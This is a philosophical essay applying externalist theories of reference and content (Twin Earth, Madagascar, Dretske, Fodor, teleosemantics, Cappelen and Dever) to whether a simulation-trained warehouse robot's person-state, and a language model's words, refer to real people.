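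Replacement also affects memory. If Oscar truly remembers having liked water as a child, the memory later becomes a false one of having liked XYZ. Ludlow accepted such shifts and pointed out that they could be useful. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water ought to believe on Twin Earth that people can drown in XYZ, which is just as dangerous. He later gave up this view of memory for another. If it were right, a robot that had learned that collisions with simulated pedestrians are costly would, after a full replacement, hold the same belief about real people. (This supposes that it has beliefs at all.)

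A third possibility is that the concept widens to cover both liquids. For words like "water", Jackman finds this more plausible than switching. A name widens less easily because it is supposed to refer to only one person or thing. *Human* and *person* are general concepts, so the robot's versions of them may come to cover real people as well as simulated ones.

### Madagascar and the dominant source

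Gareth Evans (1973) used a real case of reference shift to challenge the theory that a name refers to whatever its first users gave it to. "Madagascar", or an earlier form of it, once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors, and the name came to be used for the island. Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change* emphasises that nobody intended this and that everyone meant to use the name as others did. A chain of speakers connects today's name to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island.

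*Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, long after Polo. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) notes that Polo never saw the island, and that no European was in a position to think about it until the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came across it in about 1500.

Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that its users associate with it. The source is whatever caused them to have the information, even if the information is inaccurate. *Evans*, a University of Washington course handout, describes his example of a young man nicknamed Turnip who leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the elders wrongly think that Turnip has come back. Younger residents learn the name from the elders, who eventually die. If the elders passed on little about the original Turnip, the hermit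 becomes the dominant source and the name comes to refer to him, but if they passed on a lot, it may still refer to the man who left.

The robot's nearest equivalent to this information is whatever its network has learned about how people look and move. It learned this in the simulator, so simulated pedestrians seem to be the dominant source, though they may be more like the elders, who passed on information about somebody else. In *NavIsaacLab*, the pedestrians' movements came from recordings of real people. If real people are the source of what the robot learns in the simulator, then on Evans's proposal its concept could be about real people even before it leaves. This is less plausible when the simulated pedestrians are two discs that ignore the robot.

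Evans's proposal is disputed. Noonan argues that philosophers who reject the view that descriptions fix a name's reference still have no obvious solution to the Madagascar case, and Sainsbury (2025) argues that Evans's views need major changes to be consistent.

### Multiple grounding

Michael Devitt defends the causal theory by arguing that a name has many links to its bearer, which he calls groundings. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories* traces this defence to a 1981 book of his, and he restates it in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025). The first grounding may be a naming ceremony, but a new one occurs whenever someone uses the name because they perceive its bearer. The name's reference changes when the pattern of groundings changes. Sailors who kept using "Madagascar" while looking at the island would eventually have changed the pattern.

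This explains why one mistake doesn't change what a name refers to. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone sees Jones raking leaves, mistakes him for Smith and says that Smith is raking leaves. The speaker is looking at Jones, but "Smith" still names Smith. The first real worker the robot meets would be in Jones's position, because the state responds to the worker but its history is all with simulated pedestrians.

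Devitt's account suits a robot better than Putnam's in one respect, because Devitt says speakers can use a name without any thoughts about the name or where they got it. Putnam's speaker intends "water" to cover whatever is the same liquid as the sample. However, Devitt's theory concerns names that a community passes on, and applying it to one machine's internal state is a considerable stretch. He also doesn't say how many new groundings it takes to change what a name refers to.

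Michaelson also defends the causal theory by comparing names to musical styles. Whether Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on one record was the first scat music depended partly on what later musicians did with the style. Similarly, whether Dias made a mistake or unintentionally gave the island its name depended on how people used the name afterwards. The robot's first encounter with a real worker might also start a new use, though nobody could tell at the time.

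### A frozen robot and a learning one

Oscar can't help learning from his new surroundings, but a robot's engineers can prevent it from learning by freezing its network's weights at deployment. They can also let it keep learning. The accounts treat these two cases differently, and some invented numbers illustrate the size of the difference.

Suppose the robot meets a simulated pedestrian once per simulated minute, a million times in all, over about 694 simulated days. The simulator runs a hundred times faster than real time, so the training takes just under seven real days. The robot then works around the clock in a warehouse, where it meets a worker a thousand times a day.

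On the anchoring account, the robot's concept should shift once the robot has spent most of its life outside the simulator. That happens on day 7 if its time in the simulator is measured in clock time, and on day 695 if it is measured in simulated time. Chalmers was writing about people, for whom the choice between these two measures doesn't arise. The calculation doesn't involve the weights, so the frozen robot's concept shifts on the same day as the learning robot's.

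To apply multiple grounding, suppose that each encounter counts as one grounding and that a simple majority determines what the concept refers to. Real encounters overtake simulated ones on day 1,001. If a tenth of all groundings were enough, the reference would shift on day 112. The frozen robot may not gain any groundings, because Devitt ties a name's settled reference to an entry in the speaker's mental lexicon and to the speaker's dispositions, and the robot's equivalent of that entry never changes. If a grounding has to leave a trace, the reference of the frozen robot's concept never shifts.

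Evans doesn't say how to measure which source is dominant, so suppose that each real encounter replaces one part in 100,000 of the remaining information from the simulator. After *n* encounters, the simulator's share is (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, which falls below half after about 69,300 encounters, on day 70. For the frozen robot, the share stays at 100 per cent.

| Account | Frozen weights | Weights still learning |
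|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (Chalmers), clock time | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Anchoring, simulated time | Day 695 | Day 695 |
| Dominant source (Evans) | Never | Day 70 |
| Multiple grounding (Devitt), simple majority | Day 1,001, or never if a grounding must leave a trace | Day 1,001 |
| Start of a new practice (Michaelson) | Day 1, but only in retrospect | Day 1, but only in retrospect |

The slow-switching story doesn't specify when a thinker's concepts change. On the addition reading, the learning robot could gain a concept of real people without losing its old one. It doesn't reminisce, so it is hard to say when it would use the old concept, though it might do so if it were sent back to the simulator. The frozen robot picks up no new habits, so the usual explanation of Oscar's switch doesn't apply to it, but Goldberg's rule would still favour its current surroundings once it had been in them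 a while.

The dominant-source calculation implies, oddly, that the better the robot's skill transferred, the longer its concept might remain about simulated pedestrians. A learning algorithm usually changes a network less when there is less to correct. If the robot already handled real workers perfectly, encounters with them might barely change its network, and the simulator could remain the dominant source for years.

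### Whether the thinker could notice

Boghossian used Oscar's failure to notice the switch in an argument about self-knowledge. Suppose Oscar knew, before the move, that he was thinking about water. Years later he has forgotten nothing, but he can't say whether his earlier thoughts were about H2O or XYZ. If people who forget nothing still know what they once knew, it seems Oscar never knew what he was thinking.

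Before Boghossian's paper, Burge had argued that some judgements about one's own thoughts can't be wrong. When Oscar judges that he is thinking that water is wet, the judgement itself involves thinking that water is wet, so it is true whatever "water" means at the time. But this doesn't help him notice a shift, because the judgement would be true both before and after it. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens distinguish knowing what one thinks from being able to tell that thought apart from a similar one with different content. Many defenders of externalism accept that people lack the second ability. Burge holds that memory preserves the old content, and Brueckner suggests that Oscar forgot something, but neither reply gives Oscar a way to detect the change by reflection.

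Some philosophers reply that people can ignore such switches because they rarely happen, much as a driver can usually recognise a barn without ruling out a painted façade. This reply applies less well to a system trained in simulation, because its developers plan to move it to the real world.

A system might still notice its move from simulation to the real world. Real laser readings could be noisier than simulated ones, or an engineer could tell a language model that its practice was over. Neither would show the system that a concept now referred to something different. Jackman describes a man who learns that he has been switched between worlds several times, but not when, so he still can't tell whether last year's thoughts were about water or its twin.

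### The first day at work

At the moment of transfer, the physical robot has the same weights the simulated one had just before. Its next movement depends on those weights, the sensor readings and the hardware, and what its concept refers to has no additional effect. The later dates in the table would not affect its driving either. The frozen robot would respond to the same sequence of readings in the same way on day 1 and day 1,001. The learning robot's driving could change because of what it had learned, but nothing special need happen on day 70.

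The thought experiments also leave out the main practical difficulty, which is that a real warehouse may not closely resemble its simulator. XYZ looks and tastes like water by stipulation, so Oscar's old habits still work when he arrives. If one robot stops for a worker on its first day and an identical robot does not, because a shiny floor scatters its laser, their concepts still had the same reference on all of these accounts.

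## Theories of content applied to trained networks

The speakers in Putnam's and Devitt's examples have intentions, companions and a language. The warehouse controller has none of these, so if its person-state is about anything, something else must make it so. Several philosophers have proposed conditions under which a physical state is about something, without assuming that its owner already has thoughts. They usually test their theories on frogs, bacteria and people. A trained network is easier in one way, because its engineers can record everything that shaped it. The theories still give different answers about the controller, mostly because they differ on which parts of that record matter.

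### The disjunction problem

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a problem with this. In its example, Joan sees a small fox and believes that a cat is present. If her belief is about whatever causes it, its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Whatever Joan mistakes for a cat becomes part of the belief's content, so the proposal can't explain how her belief could be false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

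On the robot's first day at work, a real person activates a state that only simulated pedestrians had activated before. The simple proposal implies that the state means "human or simulated human" and is correct in both cases. But if a trolley later activates the state, the proposal implies that it means "human, simulated human or trolley", so the robot can't be wrong about trolleys either. A better theory has to exclude trolleys from the state's meaning and then determine whether that meaning includes real people.

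### What the state indicated during learning

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to solve the problem with a learning period. While a child is learning a concept, a teacher makes sure the right things activate it, so it carries information about them. If something else activates it later, that activation is an error. For Dretske, a state carries the information that there is a cat only if there is one and, given the state and normal background conditions, the probability of a cat is 1.

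If a state's content is fixed by the information it carries during learning, the robot's state would be about simulated pedestrians, since only those were available then. Fodor objected that nobody can say when a child's learning period ends, but this has little force against the robot, whose learning stops when the engineers freeze its weights. He also objected that information depends on what would have happened as well as on what did. The state would have activated if someone had fed the network a scan of real legs during training, so it already carried the information "human or simulated human".

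Dretske later added functions to the theory. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can acquire this function when learning puts it in control of behaviour because of what it indicates. Training connected the robot's state to its brakes because the state indicated simulated pedestrians. The state would also have responded to workers, but that played no part in the training, so its content excludes workers as well as trolleys, and the robot misrepresents every worker it stops for.

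Dretske used ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets to illustrate a further difficulty. The magnets pull the bacteria down towards oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. If someone draws them upwards with a bar magnet, they die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Similarly, the function of the robot's state may be to indicate simulated pedestrians, or only the pattern of laser readings that they produce. If it is only to indicate the pattern, the robot makes no mistake about the worker, because real shins produce much the same pattern, but its state isn't about the worker either.

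His solution was to require that a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that no single pattern of stimulation always links the thing to the creature's internal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers dispute whether this works. A frozen network with one laser scanner doesn't meet the requirement. A robot that went on to learn to recognise people by camera and by the sound of footsteps would come closer to meeting it.

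### Which response depends on which

Fodor's own theory, developed in *A Theory of Content* (1990), does not rely on a learning period. Roughly, a state means *cat* if cats cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because cats do. Foxes, for example, make Joan think of cats only because cats do. If cats lost this effect on her, foxes would lose it too, but cats would keep it even if foxes lost it. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence.

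Both simulated pedestrians and real people cause the robot's state. A change to the finished network that stopped it from responding to one would usually stop it from responding to the other, so neither response depends on the other in the one-sided way the theory requires. Both depend on the network's response to a pattern of sensor readings, so the theory seems to imply that the state is about that pattern.

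The network's history can be used to argue for either direction of dependence. The robot responds to real people only because training made it respond to simulated ones, but the engineers gave the simulated pedestrians two small discs because real legs look like that in a laser scan. Fodor meant the dependence to hold between a thinker's present dispositions, however they came about, so neither argument settles the question.

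He knew that the thought could be about a pattern of stimulation rather than a cat. He answered that people can detect a cat in indefinitely many ways, so there is no single pattern for the thought to be about. This answer, like Dretske's, is much less convincing for a robot that detects people in only one way.

### What the state is for

Teleosemantics starts from the idea that a state can have a function in roughly the way a heart does. The heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so, and a damaged heart still has this function. Similarly, a representation can have the function of corresponding to something and fail to do so. Several defenders of the theory hold that learning can also confer functions, so it is natural to try applying the theory to a network whose training algorithm keeps whatever raises the score.

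The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's visual signal. That system's function is to feed the frog, and snapping fed frogs in the past only when food was there, so she thinks the signal means "frog food here". Karen Neander looks instead at what evolution selected the visual system to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so she thinks the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there.

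In the robot, the parts of the network that set the wheel speeds use the person-state. On Millikan's approach, what the state means depends on what made braking successful during training. The presence of a simulated pedestrian ahead explains that success, but the fact that contact ahead would have lowered the score by 50 points explains it equally well. If the state means that contact would lower the score, it is false of every real worker, because there is no scoring in the warehouse.

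Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how odd such results can be. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, and so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the state red produces in them means "no snorf here", although a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means "red". Millikan accepts the result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

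On Neander's theory, the robot's concept is closer to *red*. The network was sensitive to the discs' shape and movement but not to whether they were simulated. Its state would therefore mean something like "a pair of narrow things moving at ankle height", which is true of a worker's shins. This assumes that a disc in a program can be narrow and move. Horgan would deny that, since he thinks nothing in a simulation has the spatial properties that experience presents.

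Fodor objected that functions can't settle such questions. He imagined a place where all flies are small, dark, moving things and nothing else fits that description. He argued that selection for catching flies there would equally be selection for catching small, dark, moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption unrealistic, but a programmer can make it true. In the simulator of Vaglio and colleagues, every pedestrian is a pair of moving discs, and nothing else has to be. Neander and Millikan each have a way to choose between the descriptions, but they choose differently, as in the frog example. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that no current informational or teleological theory picks out content as determinate as people usually take mental content to be.

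Bergman argues that defenders of teleosemantics can accept this. Some states may have indeterminate content, much as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. There might then be no fact about whether the robot's state applies to real workers. That seems tolerable for a robot that only has to brake, but it would be harder to accept for a system with instructions about whom to protect.

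A different objection concerns Swampman, an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson formed by a freak collision of particles. Swampman has no history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs, even though Davidson's friends couldn't tell them apart. The equivalent network would have random starting weights that happened to match the trained ones exactly. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is mistaken, just as it would once have been natural but wrong to think that water could exist without H2O. Their reply is easier to accept for a network, since part of the intuition comes from supposing that Swampman is conscious. The objection doesn't apply to the physical robot, because its weights are copied from weights that have a history of selection.

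### Training and design

A bigger problem for teleosemantics is that the robot has two candidate functions. The training signal favoured behaviour that avoided simulated pedestrians, but the engineers wanted a machine that avoids real people and presumably didn't care whether two discs in a program collided. When the robot meets a real worker, its state is false if its function comes from training, but true if its function comes from design. In the second case, the million simulated encounters in the invented example were more like practice for meeting real people.

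Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory shows how evenly matched these functions are. He requires a system to produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't. Natural selection, learning or past contributions to survival must normally have stabilised the outcome, and the system must use internal parts that carry information about its surroundings or mirror their structure. The robot could meet all these conditions. But Shea also allows design to replace stabilisation, and in this case learning and design pick out different people.

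Millikan's theory contains the same division. She suggests that a new item can derive its function from the function of the mechanism that produced it. The engineers built the simulator and the training algorithm to produce controllers that avoid people, so the controller's function would be to avoid people. Kittens may be a natural parallel. They stalk leaves and string, and one common explanation is that this play prepares them to catch prey. If so, the function of a skill practised on string may still be to catch mice.

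*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) lists three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: what its designers intended, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the humans and the AI taken together. The book doesn't choose among the three. The designers' intentions clearly favour real people as what the network's concept refers to. Survival is less clear, because a network survives training by scoring well in the simulator and survives deployment by not injuring anyone.

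A standard reason for leaving designers out is that teleosemantics is supposed to explain how anything comes to have content at all, so it can't take for granted the content of an engineer's intentions. But this matters only if the robot's content has to be original, rather than derived from the content of people's thoughts. A town map is about a town because of what people did and meant when they made it, and that explanation isn't circular. The robot's state could be about people in the same derived way.

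Engineers could also give the state a function that involves real people by selecting among trained networks, rather than relying on their intentions alone. Some philosophers conclude that recent selection determines what a trait is for, since penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight. Suppose a company tries ten frozen networks on physical robots, keeps the two that stop most reliably for people, and copies them to the rest of its fleet. Those two were selected because of how they dealt with real people, although their weights did not change during the tests.

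On Bence Nanay's view, a trait's function does not depend on its history. A trait has a function if performing that function would contribute to the organism's fitness. If staying in service counts as the robot's fitness, detecting workers contributes to it from the first morning, so the state is about workers. This view also allows Swampman to have beliefs, but the theory of functions behind it has attracted heavy criticism.

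### Shared structure

Some theories explain content by resemblance. On these theories, a map represents a town because the distances between its marks correspond to the distances between the buildings. The robot's network might contain a simple map of this kind. For example, it might have four states, one each for a pedestrian at one, two, three and four metres, with the states for neighbouring distances being the most alike. The order of the states would then match the order of the distances.

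In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the world. The same problem applies here. Call the four states *s*₁ to *s*₄, with a relation *R* that holds between each state and the next. Take any four crates in a corner of the warehouse and pair each state *s* with a crate *f*(*s*). Now define a relation *R\** on the crates:

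*R\**(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds if and only if *R*(*x*, *y*) holds.

The crates under *R\** have the same structure as the states under *R*. There are 24 ways to pair the states with the crates, and any other four objects could replace the crates. If shared structure were enough to determine what the robot's map is about, the map would be about the crates and every other set of four objects.

The usual reply is that *R\** is a relation in name only. Shea requires a correspondence that the system exploits, and Millikan requires one that explains how the system performs its function. The robot brakes at the right moment because its states match distances, and nothing it does depends on *R\**.

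That rules out the crates but not the simulated pedestrians. The states match both the simulator distances that guided braking during training and the warehouse distances that guide it now. As the simulator becomes more accurate, the two structures become more alike, and resemblance is less useful for deciding between them.

### The best interpretation

Interpretationists, such as Davidson, think that a system's states mean whatever the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to them. In one version, the best interpretation is the one that makes as many of the system's beliefs true as possible.

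By day 100 of the invented example, the robot's state has come on for 1,000,000 simulated pedestrians and 100,000 real workers. It was right about 91 per cent of the time if it means "simulated human", about 9 per cent if it means "human", and every time if it means "human or simulated human". Choosing the meaning that makes the state right most often therefore favours "human or simulated human", and would add trolleys as well.

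David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some meanings are more eligible than others. He called properties natural when they mark real similarities between things, and held that an interpretation should prefer them to artificial combinations even if it then makes somewhat fewer of the interpreted claims true. Humans are a biological species, while simulated pedestrians have less in common, since they are discs in one program and jointed bodies in another. His view therefore seems to favour "human" over "human or simulated human", and probably over "simulated human". But "narrow thing that moves" is also fairly natural, and it fits what the robot encounters both in training and after deployment.

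Favouring a biological category when interpreting the robot's state needs some justification. Lewis argued that without some such preference, far too many interpretations would fit anything anyone says, for much the reason Newman gave. This is a good argument for having some constraint, but it doesn't show how much naturalness it takes to outweigh a million errors.

Timothy Williamson proposes interpreting people in the way that maximises their knowledge rather than the number of their true beliefs. Suppose Alex thinks he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and ascribes three traits to her, all wrongly, though a stranger in New Zealand happens to have all three. If his word "she" referred to the stranger, more of his beliefs would be true, but he would gain no knowledge, since he has no contact with her. He can know that Bea is in front of him, so "she" refers to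 Bea. Cappelen and Dever adapt this idea to AI by asking which interpretation gives the interpreter the most knowledge. A warehouse manager who reads "person ahead" in a robot's log learns more if it means a human. An engineer checking the same log during training would have learned more if it meant a simulated pedestrian. The content of "person ahead" then varies with who is using the log and for what, a kind of variation that Cappelen and Dever accept in similar cases.

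Cappelen and Dever (2024) point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that interpretation needs beliefs, desires, rational action or knowledge, and that an AI system might have none of these. They suggest that people could still interpret such a system as a tool that serves human desires.

### Training as a kind of naming

The main proposal in Cappelen and Dever's book uses the example of SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants. It gives an applicant called Lucie a poor score, and she wants to know what makes its output mean that she is a high risk. They think that looking inside the network is the wrong way to find out, just as examining a banknote's threads is the wrong way to find out why it has value. They recommend externalist theories, but say that philosophers have built these around human peculiarities, so each theory must be made more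 abstract before it can apply to a machine.

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* starts with Kripke's account of names, on which parents name a baby and other people pass the name on, intending to use it for the same person. SmartCredit, the book's example of a credit-scoring network, never points at anything and has no intentions. But during its training, people labelled old cases as high or low risk, and a scoring function rewarded it for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this process anchors its output to the property of being high risk.

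They then consider a programmer called Pat, who runs short of old cases and invents some borrowers. These borrowers don't exist, so there is no fact about whether they would repay. Cappelen and Dever offer two rules for what the training anchors the network to:

- the property that all the cases with a given label in fact share
- the property that the person who applied the labels intended to mark

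The robot's pedestrians are all invented, like Pat's extra borrowers. The property they actually share is being simulated pedestrians, but the programmer who attached the 50-point penalty to them presumably meant it to mark people. The robot's state is therefore about simulated people under the first rule and about people under the second.

The scoring function used in training may also affect what a network represents. Suppose a borrower really is high risk and the network lowers its estimate of that risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under one common function, the Brier score, but by half under another, log loss. Networks trained with different functions will make different mistakes, and so may end up representing slightly different properties. Similarly, a robot that loses 50 points for hitting someone ahead and 3.5 for hitting someone beside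 it might have a state that is only about people ahead.

Two more of Cappelen and Dever's cases resemble the robot's move to the warehouse. In one, someone trains a network on photographs of ducks in Oslo and emails it to a computer in Austin. It isn't obvious that the copy's output is about ducks. In the other, a cancer detector keeps learning until its outputs no longer match its original labels. It might have become better at finding cancer, found a more useful medical category, or gone wrong. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on how people decide to talk about these systems.

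Cappelen and Dever also describe Lockdown, a program that reports whether it is safe to go out. Its output "safe" means safe in Oslo when someone runs it for Oslo, and safe in Stockholm when someone runs it for Stockholm. The robot's state could work similarly and mean "person here", where "here" is wherever the sensor readings come from. It would then have referred to simulated people during training and would refer to real people now, with no change in its meaning. However, Cappelen and Dever leave open what makes an output depend on context in this way. A frozen network would behave the same whether or not its state depended on context like this.

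### The picture-book reply

Learning a concept from stand-ins doesn't by itself make the concept about the stand-ins. A child may learn the word "tiger" from a picture book, years before seeing a tiger. The child's concept is still about tigers, and a child who later points at a tiger in a zoo and says "tiger" is correct. By the same reasoning, the fact that the robot met only simulated people in training doesn't show that its concept is about simulated people. If this argument works, the robot's concept was about real people from the beginning, and what it refers to doesn't have to change when the robot starts work.

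Two things seem to explain the child's success. The drawings depict tigers, and adults use them to teach children about tigers.

Simulated pedestrians probably meet the first condition. A drawing doesn't need to be very lifelike to depict something, since a few lines can depict a man if someone drew them as a man. The figures in *NavIsaacLab* are a little like photographs, because they move as real people did in recordings. The two discs in the simulator of Vaglio and colleagues are more like a stick figure. On Evans's account the discs are the weaker case, because little of the information in them came from people, but their crudeness doesn't stop them from depicting people.

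The second condition is needed because people also use depictions for other purposes. A chess knight depicts a horse, but a child who learns how it moves hasn't learned anything about horses. Likewise, the pedestrians in a driving game may depict people, but a network trained only to win the game isn't learning about people in the relevant sense. Suppose one company trains a network to win the game, and another uses the same program to train an identical network for delivery robots. According to the picture-book reply, only the second network has a state about real people. If the first company later sold its network to a robot maker, that network's state would at first still be about figures in a game.

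An externalist can accept that identical networks differ in this way. It is harder to say whether the learner has to take part in the teaching. The child takes part by taking "tiger" to mean whatever the adult pointing at the page means by it, and by accepting corrections, such as that tigers are much bigger than the picture. Training only adjusts the controller's weights according to a score, and the controller is not aware of being taught. Cappelen and Dever's second rule would still let the training help determine what the controller's concepts refer to, because the rule puts the trainer's intention in place of the learner's.

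An example from the same book suggests that this gives the learner less than the child has. Handlers train wasps to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar, and the wasps learn to fly towards the smell of TNT and try to extract sugar from its source. To the handlers, a wasp's flight means that there are explosives. If anything in the wasp represents its goal, it presumably represents sugar. The flight can mean both things because both the handlers and the wasp use it. Similarly, a line in the robot's log may mean that there is a person ahead, because engineers trained the network to produce such lines and people rely on them. It doesn't follow that the state means *person* when it controls the robot's wheels.

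A language model in a simulated office is closer to the child. It has read about simulations and rehearsals, and a developer can tell it that the people in an exercise stand for real users. But this helps only if the model's words refer to anything at all, which the octopus argument and the vector grounding problem both call into question.

### Alien contents

So far, the candidates have all been properties that people can name. In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever consider systems whose contents match nothing in human languages. They imagine an AI that searches medical, weather and crime records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. The cause it identifies doesn't fit any existing category such as disease or violence. The robot's state might be a small-scale example of this. It may track a complicated feature of laser readings that nobody has a word for, and that roughly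 coincides with people in the simulator but less so in a warehouse.

They apply the idea to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Engineers can't give an AI this law if it has no concept of injury or harm. But they could look for a related concept by checking whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept means. In the disc simulator, the network receives only a drop in score in place of harm. Flourishing affects that number only through the engineers who chose it, so the answer again depends on whether the engineers' purposes count.

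Eklund, in the draft paper *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that some of these contents should be called alien. He compares contents like the unknown cause to Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. "Grue" is strange, but it is still a predicate, and Eklund would reserve "alien" for languages with a different structure. "Human or simulated human" is no more alien than "grue". He also notes that people may talk as if AI systems had contents only because it is convenient.

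An engineer could take that suggestion further and do without content, treating the robot's person-state simply as evidence that someone is ahead and asking only how reliable it is. Cappelen and Dever discuss this view and doubt that it avoids the problem. Tiny changes to an image can make a network miss a stop sign, which suggests that the network was responding to some other property that coincided with stop signs in its training data. Anyone who relies on the network in new conditions needs a reason to expect the coincidence to continue. Cappelen and Dever conjecture that a full explanation of the network's reliability would come close to being a theory of content.

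### Choosing among the theories

The table applies each theory to the disc-trained robot. The philosophers stated the general conditions, but the verdicts are extensions they did not make.

| Theory | What the person-state is about | Is it correct when a real worker is ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, with a function from learning | Simulated pedestrians, or a pattern of readings | No, or yes if it is about the pattern |
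| Fodor, asymmetric dependence | A pattern of readings | Yes, but it isn't about the worker |
| Millikan, function from training | Simulated pedestrians, or contact that costs points | No |
| Millikan, function derived from the engineers' purpose | People | Yes |
| Neander | Pairs of narrow moving things | Yes |
| Shea | Simulated pedestrians by learning, people by design | Depends on which function counts |
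| Nanay | Workers, once the robot is in service | Yes |
| Structural resemblance | Simulated and real people equally | Yes |
| Interpretation, maximising truth | Whatever sets it off | Yes, and so it is for a trolley |
| Interpretation, with Lewis's natural kinds | Probably humans | Yes |
| Cappelen and Dever, property the cases share | Simulated pedestrians | No |
| Cappelen and Dever, property the trainer intended | People | Yes |

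The biggest disagreement is whether the engineers' purposes can help determine what the state is about. If they can, the state is probably about people, and the picture-book reply succeeds at least for borrowed content. If only the training signal counts, the state is probably about simulated pedestrians or something simpler. Studying the network won't settle this, because both sides can agree on every weight and score.

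Some of the other disagreements depend partly on facts that engineers can discover or change. They can find out whether a network recognises people in several ways or only one, which matters for Dretske's and Fodor's theories. They can also choose between candidate networks by testing them on real people, which gives the chosen networks a history of selection outside the simulator. Neither step would show that the state has determinate content. Bergman defends indeterminacy for simple representations such as the frog's, and the robot's state may be simple enough for the same argument to apply.

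## Arguments about whether language models' words refer

Unlike the warehouse controller, a language model learns the word "human" from text that people wrote, before it enters any simulation. If it also acquired the word's reference from that text, the word already refers to real people when the model starts practicing in the simulated office.

Several philosophers and linguists doubt that language models' words refer to things in the world. They mostly discuss models that have learned from text, so this section covers their arguments before discussing the simulated office.

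### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller ask what a system could learn from text alone. They imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

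The octopus can handle small talk. When the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply convincingly with vague praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never linked "bear" or "stick" to anything outside the messages. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. Form is the marks or sounds, and meaning is the link between them and what speakers want to communicate, which is usually about the world.

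The argument doesn't depend on the emergency. People have written a lot about bears and improvised weapons, so a model trained on enough of that text may give sensible advice. Bender and Koller argue that even an octopus that imitated the islanders' use of "coconut" perfectly would not know what the word means.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether the words a model produces refer to anything, regardless of what the model has learned.

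Suppose some ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, since Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved this.

Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is false and describes Gödel better. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

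Mandelkern and Linzen apply this externalism, familiar from Twin Earth, to models. A model trained on Luke's article would receive the same word with the same history. The objection that models get only strings of symbols leaves out where those strings came from. By this reasoning, "human" in a model's output could refer to humans even if the model had never had contact with one.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that shows text and turns his brainwaves into messages. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and hold ordinary conversations, most people would probably accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber.

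However, Izzy has a mind and may intend to use words as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen think reference may require an implicit intention of this kind, which even a small child can have but ants lack. They leave open whether models can have it and don't claim a decisive argument that models' words refer.

### Water and oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't fully explain its reference, even when people use it. H2O played a part in the history of "water" on Earth and XYZ did not, which helps explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ. But oxygen was present wherever H2O was, so it has the same place in the word's history, and that history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen.

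Ostertag's argument relies on the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that explaining why one thing is so rather than another requires citing a difference between them. One possible difference is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure H2O. But chemists also use the word for drinking water, which isn't pure, and even in the laboratory, what they count as water varies with the experiment. Speakers would therefore have to defer only to the right uses. Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain how they do this without mentioning their beliefs or abilities.

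The same gap exists for "human". Human bodies and mammals were also present whenever people talked about the humans around them. Models also learn from novels, so invented people are part of the word's history.

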